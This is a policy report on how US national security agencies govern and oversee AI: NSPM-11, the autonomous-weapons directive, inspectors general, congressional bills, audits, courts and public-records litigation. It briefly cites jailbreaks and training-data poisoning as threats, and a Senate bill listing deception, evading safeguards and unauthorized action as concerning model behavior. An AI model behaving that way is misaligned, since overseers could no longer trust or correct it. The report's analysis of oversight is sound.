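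NSPM-11 sets broad principles instead of a list of banned uses. National security agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias. Their AI must be reliable and controllable, which includes being able to monitor and correct it. Commanders and agency heads are "responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls commanders "personally accountable", but the memorandum doesn't use the word "personally", set a penalty for violations or give anyone a right to sue over them.

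The administration argues that earlier rules slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals pressed ahead, and that accountability should run through a chain of command to elected leaders. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, partly agrees in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards and puts accountability with the people who already have authority. But he notes that it doesn't settle who decides what counts as lawful surveillance, and he wants Congress to write the limits into law.

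A ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds little where the law is permissive, and an "all lawful purposes" contract has the same weakness. The framework's ban on tracking protesters was more useful to an inspector because it described the prohibited conduct. Accountability also requires someone to discover violations, and a commander who wanted the results of a search is a poor choice to investigate that search.

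More specific rules may be coming. NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems. The policy is supposed to match civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the missing rules may exist but be classified.

Agencies do not have to revise their internal policies until that guidance arrives. ICD 505, the intelligence agencies' AI directive, is therefore probably still in force, unless ODNI treats it as guidance associated with NSM-25.

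Cybersecurity rules don't have the same gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* requires protections for national security systems that are "equivalent to or exceed" those for other federal systems. The 2026 defence act also requires a department-wide policy on AI security and governance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The risks it lists include poisoned training data, jailbreaks and unauthorized access. These risks mostly concern attackers, whereas an analyst who misuses a model may have every permission the system requires.

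NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum has no similar reporting rule for agencies that use AI in risky ways.

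### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department last updated it in January 2023. The directive, titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

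The directive classifies weapons mainly by what the human operator does. If a model ranks 40 possible targets and an officer picks one, the officer has selected the target, so the system is not an autonomous weapon under these definitions. This is true even if the officer accepts the model's first choice within seconds. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

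CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring programs that shape a decision to strike under closer review, even when a person gives the final order. If each new model required another senior review, it could also slow the department considerably, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes the more modest change of tightening the definitions, because people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic" interchangeably.

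NSPM-11 ordered a new version of the directive by September 3. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rushing the revision. Gallego (2026) says the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within set areas and can be stopped. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if a revision shortened testing or left less room for human judgment. No revision appears to be public, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. OpenAI's contract cites that version by date, so a new one might not change the contract's testing term.

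### Who can look inside

Five kinds of office inside the executive branch, with widely differing legal powers, could examine how the military or an intelligence agency uses a model.

| Office | Access to classified material | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department inspector general | All department records, but the secretary can block inquiries into subjects such as war plans and intelligence | The president appoints, with Senate approval, and must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removal |
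| Agency privacy and civil liberties officers | Material and staff they consider necessary | Work for the agency head |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Relevant records of any executive agency | Five members whom the president appoints with Senate approval, no more than three from one party |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Department records the director considers necessary | The president appoints, with Senate approval; reports to the secretary |
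| CDAO | As its policy work requires; not an investigative office | Reports to the under secretary for research and engineering |

### The Pentagon's AI office

The CDAO is responsible for the department's AI policy, including "Responsible AI". In 2022 the department set out 64 tasks under that heading, such as building testing tools and appointing a responsible official in each part of the military. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 of them were still incomplete by April 2026.

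The division in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February. Its working council, where different parts of the department discuss problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended hiring the missing staff and giving the council clear duties and a meeting schedule.

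GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said their use had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten examples can't show how common these problems are across 378 uses. But continuous monitoring is a basic safeguard for software that can give wrong answers, and the people responsible for a system should know whether it has this safeguard.

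The office also lost standing within the Pentagon. A 2021 memo had the CDAO report directly to the deputy secretary, a position meant to "empower" it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the department moved it under research and engineering, which Emil Michael leads. Some analysts feared the move would bury the office's work, while Andrew Mapes argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it let the CDAO deliver AI "much more quickly". He may well be right, but the office that sets safeguards now answers to an official whose main duties include getting new technology into use.

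The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. GAO notes that under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, it includes using models free from "usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. A Responsible AI official who wanted to keep a developer's restriction would therefore be arguing against the department's definition.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be "considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, testing helps the military as much as it protects the public, because troops need to know when a tool will fail. In January 2025, the CDAO described a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on military medical tasks and reported over 800 possible weaknesses or biases. The office does not appear to have published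 anything similar about the models on its classified networks.

### Inspectors general and testers

An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside an agency, and can demand records that the CDAO might have to ask for. In a November 2024 evaluation of how the department manages AI, the Pentagon's inspector general found that two documents defining the CDAO's role were still drafts in June 2024, which left its responsibilities unclear to the rest of the department. GAO has since cited a directive that sets out the CDAO's duties, so the department has apparently finished at least one of the two documents.

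That evaluation covered management. The inspector general does not appear to have published a review of what users ask Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok on classified systems, or of how often the answers are wrong, though a classified review could exist.

Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. The offices kept working under other leaders with the same legal powers, but those leaders now know that a president can remove them without notice and that a court may not reinstate them.

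The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions. The office has issued a manual on testing systems that contain AI, but it does not appear to have published an evaluation of any of the four developers' models. Its work centres on large acquisition programs, so it could overlook a prototype contract for a chatbot. A system such as Maven would be a more natural subject.

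In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's separate test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said the cut would remove duplicated work and save money. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that it signalled faster adoption of AI without "the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s". The military services and the CDAO can still run their own tests, but they also want the systems to succeed, so they have more at stake in reporting failure than a separate test office does.

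The department also moved in 2025 to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders avoid killing civilians and learn from strikes that have killed them. Congress established the center by law, so the department can't abolish it on its own, but it can leave posts empty. That would leave fewer specialists to work out whether a model's mistake contributed to such a strike.

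These cuts came during a wider reduction in the Pentagon's civilian workforce. GAO found that the department had no plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. So the department may not know how much testing or oversight it has lost.

### Civil liberties officers and the oversight Board

By law, the Defense Department and the main intelligence agencies each have an officer for privacy and civil liberties. These officers advise on new policies, handle complaints and report on their work at least twice a year. The law also entitles them to be consulted on decisions, so they are well placed to influence a classified AI system before anyone uses it. But they work for the agency head, who can reject their advice.

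The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, also announced in August 2025 that it would cut its staff by more than 40 percent. It is unclear how much of that reduction fell on its civil liberties staff.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is more independent because it is outside the agencies it reviews. It focuses mainly on counterterrorism and has published detailed reports on classified surveillance programs in that area. It held a public forum on AI in national security in July 2024 but does not appear to have published a review of any generative model in classified use.

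In January 2025 Trump removed the Board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the Board needs a quorum of three to open a new review. Without a quorum, its legal access to secret records is of little use. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold.

### An analyst searching data about Americans

Suppose a Defense Department intelligence agency buys 2 million phone-location records from a data broker. An analyst there, working on a Top Secret network, asks a model to use the records to list everyone who attended a protest outside a military base in Ohio and find where each person sleeps. The protest was peaceful, and nearly everyone on the list is American.

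| Rule or office | Does it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 and the public inventories | No | The model is in a national security system at an exempt agency |
| 2024 framework | Not since June 2026 | It banned tracking people solely for exercising their rights |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | It bars unlawful surveillance, without defining it |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | The search involves no weapon |
| Pentagon rules on intelligence about Americans | Yes | The search needs an authorized purpose |
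| Inspectors general and civil liberties officers | Yes | They can examine the search and its legal basis |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Only if the search is part of counterterrorism | It also needs a quorum |
| Operational test office and CDAO | Probably not | Neither investigates individual searches |

The most useful rule is Defense Department Manual 5240.01, which predates all of the AI memoranda and applies whether or not an analyst uses an AI model. The attorney general approved the manual in 2016, and it carries out Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence. It bars defence intelligence agencies from collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. It also requires analysts to tailor their searches to retrieve as little irrelevant information about Americans as practicable.

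The search would break the manual's rules if its only purpose was to identify protesters. If the agency had good evidence that two foreign spies were using the protest to meet a contact, a search for their two phones could be lawful, but the full list of addresses would still be hard to justify. An inspector would need the analyst's reasons as well as the log to tell the two cases apart.

Someone also has to notice the search. Defense Department rules require staff to report a "questionable intelligence activity". A colleague who sees the list could take it to the agency's inspector general without breaking secrecy rules, but might hesitate if the order came from a supervisor. In a September 2025 speech, Hegseth promised to end anonymous complaints to inspectors general, which would make reporting a supervisor riskier.

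## Congress, auditors, courts and public records

Congress has the strongest outside claim to information about AI on classified networks, because its committees can lawfully receive secrets. But members depend heavily on what agencies tell them, and most of the AI reporting duties Congress drafted in 2026 had apparently not become law by early December. Auditors can examine the Pentagon more easily than the CIA. Courts seldom hear challenges to secret surveillance, because few people can prove that it affected them. Anyone can request government records, though, and the public learned much of what it knows about the military's AI contracts through a lawsuit over one such request.

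### What Congress has a right to know

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that an agency is planning. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action, meaning a secret attempt to influence events abroad. An agency planning a large surveillance program around a model would have to tell the committees, but an agency adding a model to an existing program could decide that the change wasn't significant enough to report.

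The House and Senate armed services committees oversee the military, including programs such as Maven. The Defense Department must report on its special access programs to these committees and to the appropriations subcommittees that fund the department. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can waive the normal reports and inform only the senior members of each committee.

A system that serves both the military and intelligence agencies can escape congressional oversight because committees split responsibility for it. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee complains of "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs that "impede oversight". The complaint concerns space programs, but similar siloes could hide a model that an intelligence agency shares with a combat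 command.

Committees handle most secret material in closed briefings, where officials can speak freely to members and cleared staff. Committees also write some legislation in private. The House intelligence committee approved its 2027 bill in a closed session, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The Senate committee's report has a classified annex, which any senator may read under the committee's rules. A member who learns in a briefing that an agency has misused a model can question officials or try to cut the program's funding, but can't easily rally the public against it.

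Agencies also sometimes ignore what Congress requires. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 required the Director of National Intelligence and the defense secretary to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2026 notes that the group did not exist and that the agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". A statutory deadline is therefore weak evidence that a committee received what was due.

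### Reporting duties already in force

Congress sets most of its rules for military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025, after votes of 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 of that act requires the Pentagon to report each waiver of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to the congressional defence committees. Each report must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. Lawfare adds that the section gives Congress some view of the department's legal analysis. The Pentagon would have to report a decision to skip the review of a drone that picks its own targets, but not the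 use of a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve, since the directive does not class such a model as an autonomous weapon.

The act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. The bill tells the committee to write "a proactive policy" for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, which could match people at any mental task (DefenseScoop, 2025). According to LawAI, the act also requires a standard framework for assessing models already in use. This could give congressional committees comparable results for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. However, the framework mainly concerns the quality of the models, and a committee investigating misuse would need to know what people had asked them.

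Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track the "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability" and other qualities of its AI. This should at least create records that an intelligence committee can demand.

### The stalled 2027 defence act

The defence act for fiscal year 2027 would go further, but Congress does not appear to have passed it as of early December. The House approved its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before over the war in Iran, not the AI provisions. The House also arranged to attach its bill to a disputed voter identification measure, which made agreement harder. As late as mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a Senate committee draft.

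That Senate draft has the most detailed rules on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), covered systems would have to let a person supervise them, step in and take manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. An investigator could use those records to check whether a bad strike resulted from old data, a model's mistake or an officer's decision.

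The draft would also set up a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would include ordinary errors, such as a wrong target location, that state incident laws leave out. The draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. It would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, putting into law a limit much like one in the framework that Trump withdrew in June.

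The committee's draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

A House Armed Services subcommittee draft covers similar subjects. It includes an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program, an update of the policy on autonomous systems, a framework for deploying models rapidly and a plan to modernise Top Secret networks. Both chambers want some form of incident reporting, so that idea has a fair chance of surviving a compromise. Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than six decades, so some version of the bill will probably become law eventually.

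### The 2027 intelligence bills

The intelligence committees write a separate authorization act each year. The Senate committee approved its 2027 bill by 14 votes to 3, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The House committee approved a different version in July. Neither appears to have become law. Congress passed the 2026 intelligence act as part of that year's defence act, and if it plans to do so again, the fight over the defence act is delaying the intelligence act too.

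The text of the Senate bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains these duties for the intelligence agencies:

| Section | Requirement | Recipient | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 702 | Report on AI that informs lethal targeting, including each tool, its autonomy and any human review | Intelligence committees; unclassified, with an optional classified annex | 180 days |
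| 703 | Process for tracking incidents that compromise AI systems | None named in Congress | 180 days |
| 705 | Report on new AI uses that agencies are considering for the coming year | Intelligence committees; classified | 90 days, then every 180 days until October 2032 |
| 706 | Policy requiring labels on AI output that could inform lethal targeting | Agency staff who later handle the data | 60 days |
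| 707 | Briefing on how AI could cause accidental escalation with another country | Intelligence committees | 180 days, or 30 days after the research ends if that is sooner |

Section 705 would probably help the committees most, because they would hear about a use before it began. Each report would have to describe the risks, the tests the agency had done and those it still needed. Suppose the NSA wanted a model to choose which intercepted calls its analysts should read. The committees could ask how many important calls the model had missed in trials, and could object while the plan was still easy to change.

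The section's definition of a new use is less secure. It covers uses missing from an agency's inventory, uses that break a restriction in that inventory, and uses that executive-branch policy classes as "high-impact". The president can rewrite that policy, as Trump did in June, and agencies compile their own inventories. An agency with one broad entry, such as "language model for analysis", could argue that it already covered many later uses.

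Section 703 is weak in a different way because it defines incidents in computer-security terms, as compromises of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That definition would cover a stolen password, but it might not cover a confidently worded, false summary of an intercepted message, even if officials acted on it.

Under section 706, a label would have to name the model, the task it did and a person who could answer questions. It would stay attached to the data, so an officer planning a strike could see that a model had identified a building as a barracks. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, credits him with measures on AI in potentially lethal decisions, presumably including the label requirement and the targeting report.

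Besides requiring reports, the bill would bar the agencies from using models found to have generated sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, unless someone fixes the problem (Section 711). Section 704 would have the NSA open a secure test facility to academic and private researchers, who could examine a developer's unreleased model with its permission. The NSA could restrict what they published only to protect classified or proprietary information. Neither section would let outsiders test a model as an agency runs it.

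The House bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, give the community's inspector general new powers, and significantly increase spending on frontier models. It would also bar agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), which cites a case of abuse in the agencies' classified budgets.

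### Separate bills on military AI

Democrats introduced several bills on military AI in mid-2026. The Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee put most of a June 8 bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed into the Senate's draft defence act, along with large parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each offered proposals. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also prohibit using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which the committee's draft does not do.

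The Arms Control Association notes that the Coons-Reed text has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Domestic surveillance was one of the two issues over which Anthropic and the Pentagon split. If Congress passes the committee's draft unchanged, contracts may still be the main source of limits on analysing purchased data about Americans.

In June, Representative Valerie Foushee proposed amending the House bill to add a provision on AI risks. Her text, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), covers domestic surveillance, tracking and profiling that implicate the Fourth Amendment, and weapons that engage targets without meaningful human control. It is unclear whether the House adopted the proposal.

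Another pending Senate bill, S. 4656, lists "materially concerning model behavior" that could endanger the Defense Department, including deception, evading safeguards and acting without authorization. A rule based on behavior would cover dangerous conduct that caused no casualties, which most categories in California's incident law do not.

### Control of spending and the next Congress

Congress can also withhold money. By law, an intelligence agency may generally spend only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, and a classified schedule lists the amount for each. Congress can also attach conditions to spending. The Senate's intelligence bill, for instance, forbids spending to move one Homeland Security intelligence office into a building that the department doesn't own. Congress could similarly bar spending on any AI model whose developer or host keeps no audit log.

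The November bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The four AI contracts of July 2025 would together cost $800 million at their full ceilings, or about 0.07 percent of that. Programs this small are hard to find in the budget, and a committee could easily approve the total without asking what limits the contracts contain.

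Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. In *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities*, Brest (2026) wrote in mid-November that Republicans had only a couple of weeks to pass what they could of Trump's agenda. The draft defence and intelligence acts, like all other bills, will expire if they haven't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3. The next Congress could reintroduce the same text, but the reporting deadlines would be later.

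The larger change is who runs the committees. A chair decides which hearings to hold and usually controls subpoenas, while the minority can usually only request information. Reed is the senior Democrat on Senate Armed Services and would normally become its chair if Democrats won a majority. Under him, the committee could demand the classified contracts with Google and xAI, the test results for each model and any log of refused requests. It could also call the officials who wrote OpenAI's redacted section on system oversight to testify.

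The defence budget gives the new majority some bargaining power, because a department that wants more money has a reason to answer Congress's questions. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the likely next chair of House Armed Services is talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion, well below the $1.15 trillion in the House's 2027 bill.

Trump can still veto any new limit on military AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The administration can also resist a committee's subpoena, and enforcing it in court could take years. Hearings and document requests are therefore more likely than new law in early 2027.

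### Reports to Congress drafted by AI

Pentagon officials have encouraged staff to use GenAI.mil to write the reports that Congress requires. Under Secretary Emil Michael described loading the source papers into the system and having it draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes an account from another official, Jacob Glassman, who asked a short-staffed team to try the same thing. A week later, the team told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives the instruction to the team as "do the best you can".

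The officials have a real problem to solve, because the number of reports that Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. If half of those took 200 hours each, cutting that to five hours each would free about 65 people to do other work full time. Section 616 of the Senate's intelligence bill would also repeal reporting requirements that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

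The time saved is less welcome when the report is a committee's main source. Staff who spend 200 hours on a report use some of that time to call other offices, find missing records and argue about what the evidence means. A model given a folder of papers can only summarise those papers. If the file on a failed test is missing, the draft will omit the failure and may still read well. Glassman's praise does not resolve this concern, because he did not identify the report or describe any check of its accuracy.

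Committees could ask each agency to disclose whether a model drafted a report, which model it was and who checked the facts. The Senate's labelling rule would not require this, since it covers only intelligence that could inform lethal targeting. Disclosure matters most for reports about AI, since a department might use Gemini to draft its account of Gemini's reliability.

GenAI.mil handles only unclassified data, so staff can't use it to draft the classified reports on new AI uses that section 705 would require. They could use models on the Secret and Top Secret networks instead.

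### The Government Accountability Office

GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records and can sue an agency that withholds them. Its auditors can hold clearances and issue classified reports. It usually acts when a committee asks or a law requires it to, so what it audits depends partly on what members of Congress already suspect.

GAO's position is much weaker with intelligence agencies. It cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 114 tells agencies to cooperate with auditors but generally keeps them out of core work such as collecting and analysing intelligence. GAO could probably examine whether the CIA overpaid for a model, but it would struggle to examine whether the model summarised intercepted messages accurately.

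In December 2025 GAO audited an administrative subject, the intelligence director's data on security clearances, and found serious problems with the data's reliability. The Senate committee endorsed its recommendations. The committee has also told GAO to audit the intelligence unit that helps vet Chinese students' visa applications, with a first briefing due within 180 days. A committee can therefore send auditors into an intelligence office, and it could order a similar audit of AI.

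GAO has reported more on the military, including in an October 2026 report on the responsible-AI tasks the Pentagon has not finished. In a March 2026 GAO report on AI across the government, experts warned that AI makes it easier to combine data from different agencies and use it for unintended purposes. GAO asked the White House budget office to identify the privacy risks and give agencies guidance.

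These reports describe management problems, such as missing staff, late policies and uncertain monitoring. GAO does not appear to have published an audit of what users ask a model on a classified network. It could attempt one at the Pentagon, where it has strong access rights, by sampling logs from Maven and checking the model's answers against the source documents.

### The surveillance court and the problem of standing

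The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a group of federal judges who meet in secret to decide whether the government may wiretap suspected foreign agents in the United States. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the court has also reviewed general rules for collecting foreigners' messages from American companies. Those rules cover how analysts may search the messages for information about Americans, and they should apply equally when an analyst uses a model to search.

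The judges can order changes, but they rely on the government to describe its systems accurately. In 2011 the court found that part of an NSA program violated the Fourth Amendment because it collected Americans' domestic messages. The judge noted that the government had revealed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program for the third time in less than three years. The government would find it even harder to describe a system accurately if the system used a model that searches in ways its operators don't fully understand.

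Agencies don't need this court's permission for much of their surveillance, including purchases of location data from brokers and most collection abroad that doesn't target Americans. In the earlier Ohio example, no judge would see the analyst's request for a list of protesters.

To sue in an ordinary court, the protesters would need standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. They wouldn't know about the list, so they couldn't prove they were on it. In a similar case, *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), civilians challenged the Army's monitoring of political activity, and the Supreme Court held that a general fear of being watched was not enough for standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists argued that the government was probably intercepting their calls with foreigners. They lost five to four because they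 could not show that interception was "certainly impending".

A plaintiff with better evidence can still lose, because the government may argue that the case cannot continue without exposing state secrets. An appeals court dismissed a challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation on that ground in 2021. Criminal defendants are in a somewhat stronger position because prosecutors must notify them before using evidence from this kind of surveillance, though the notice need not reveal that a model picked out their messages.

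Anthropic could sue because it knew exactly what the government had done to it, and its cases put sworn evidence about Claude Gov on the public record. A person whom a model wrongly flags usually doesn't know enough about what the government did to sue.

### The Intercept's public-records lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. If the agency doesn't respond properly, the requester can sue without showing any injury, which avoids the standing problem. A judge can inspect disputed pages in private, though judges usually defer to officials on what is secret. The act doesn't cover a company's own files, and separate laws let the CIA and NSA exclude many operational files from their searches.

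The Intercept used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, and many are heavily redacted.

Earlier announcements had disclosed little beyond the deals' size and general purpose. The documents state that the companies would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They show that Google agreed to teach the military about responsible AI, and that the companies would brief officials in classified and unclassified settings. They also reveal the exchange of military plans and company forecasts, and OpenAI's promise to place engineers with combat commands. Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, said this appeared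 to be the first explicit account of how closely the laboratories and the Pentagon work together.

The redactions cover some of the most important parts, including the descriptions of new items that later versions of the agreements required the companies to deliver. The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information and confidential business information. Since 2019, the business exemption has not required a company to show that disclosure would seriously harm it. Companies normally get a chance to object before an agency releases their information.

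When The Intercept published its findings in September 2026, it was still waiting for the government to release the classified-network contracts of OpenAI's competitors, and for a corrected copy of P00003, the disputed document on refusals. Neither appears to have become public since.

The lawsuit has been valuable mainly for what it shows about contract terms. Contracts can show what a company agreed to supply and, where the text is unredacted, what limits both sides accepted. They don't show what an analyst typed or how a model answered, and a request for those logs would probably fail because they are classified.

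Congress may also narrow the act. Section 701 of the Senate's intelligence bill would set up a program in which the NSA and AI companies exchange information about foreign threats. Anything a company shares under the program would be exempt from public-records laws, and officials could not choose to release it. Companies may share more freely if competitors can't read what they submit. But the exemption could also hide a report that foreign hackers had tampered with a model's training data.

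### Whistleblower channels

Government staff and contractors can report misuse of a classified model without breaking secrecy law if they tell people authorized to hear it. An intelligence employee or contractor with an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law involving classified information, can take it to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the concern is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The employee or contractor can also go to the committees directly, after notifying the inspector general and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

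The procedure can fail if a senior official blocks a complaint. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld it from Congress. Officials can also delay the security instructions. Section 306 of the Senate's intelligence bill would give inspectors general seven days to provide them, but the bill is not yet law.

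Service members may lawfully contact members of Congress and inspectors general. A separate law protects employees of defence contractors who tell recipients including Congress, an inspector general and GAO about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety. If the report contains secrets, the recipient must also be cleared to receive them.

These protections are poorly suited to some AI problems. An OpenAI engineer at a combat command might see an officer use ChatGPT in a way that crosses one of OpenAI's published red lines but is probably legal. The engineer could be punished for reporting it, because a breach of company policy may not count as lawbreaking or gross mismanagement. The contractor law also less clearly covers staff working under a prototype agreement like OpenAI's, which is not a standard procurement contract.

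Retaliation is harder to challenge in intelligence work. A defence contractor's employee can eventually take a claim to federal court, but intelligence staff and contractors must generally rely on inspectors general and agency heads for a remedy. Losing a clearance can end a career in this field, and even an employee who wins a review may have been unable to work for months or years.

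## What overseers learned about use in combat

The US military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president and in the air campaign against Iran that began on February 28. Most of what outsiders know about its role in either operation comes from anonymous sources. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike hit a primary school. The Pentagon's investigation of that strike, apparently still unpublished in early December, should show how well overseers can find out what software contributed to a strike.

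### The raid in Venezuela

US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro on January 3. On February 13 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters repeated the report in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Axios then found two sources who said the same. In March, sources who spoke to the Washington Post also linked the platform containing Claude to the raid, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*.

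The military probably did use Claude, since three news organisations reported it citing their own sources, but what it used Claude for is unknown. Claude's abilities range from processing PDFs to piloting drones, according to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Venezuela's defence ministry said the attack killed 83 people, so it matters whether Claude summarised background papers or helped choose what to bomb.

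No official appears to have publicly confirmed the use. A senior administration official came close, complaining to Axios that Anthropic had "asked whether their software was used for the raid". An Anthropic executive had asked Palantir that question, according to Scientific American. The California court record adds some support, though it does not name the operation. Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on any specific operation.

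Reports of civilian deaths might have prompted an official inquiry, but The Intercept (2026) reports that Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America, had no mechanism for handling such evidence. When Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, tried to send its evidence to the command, the Pentagon redirected the group to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had been trying to close.

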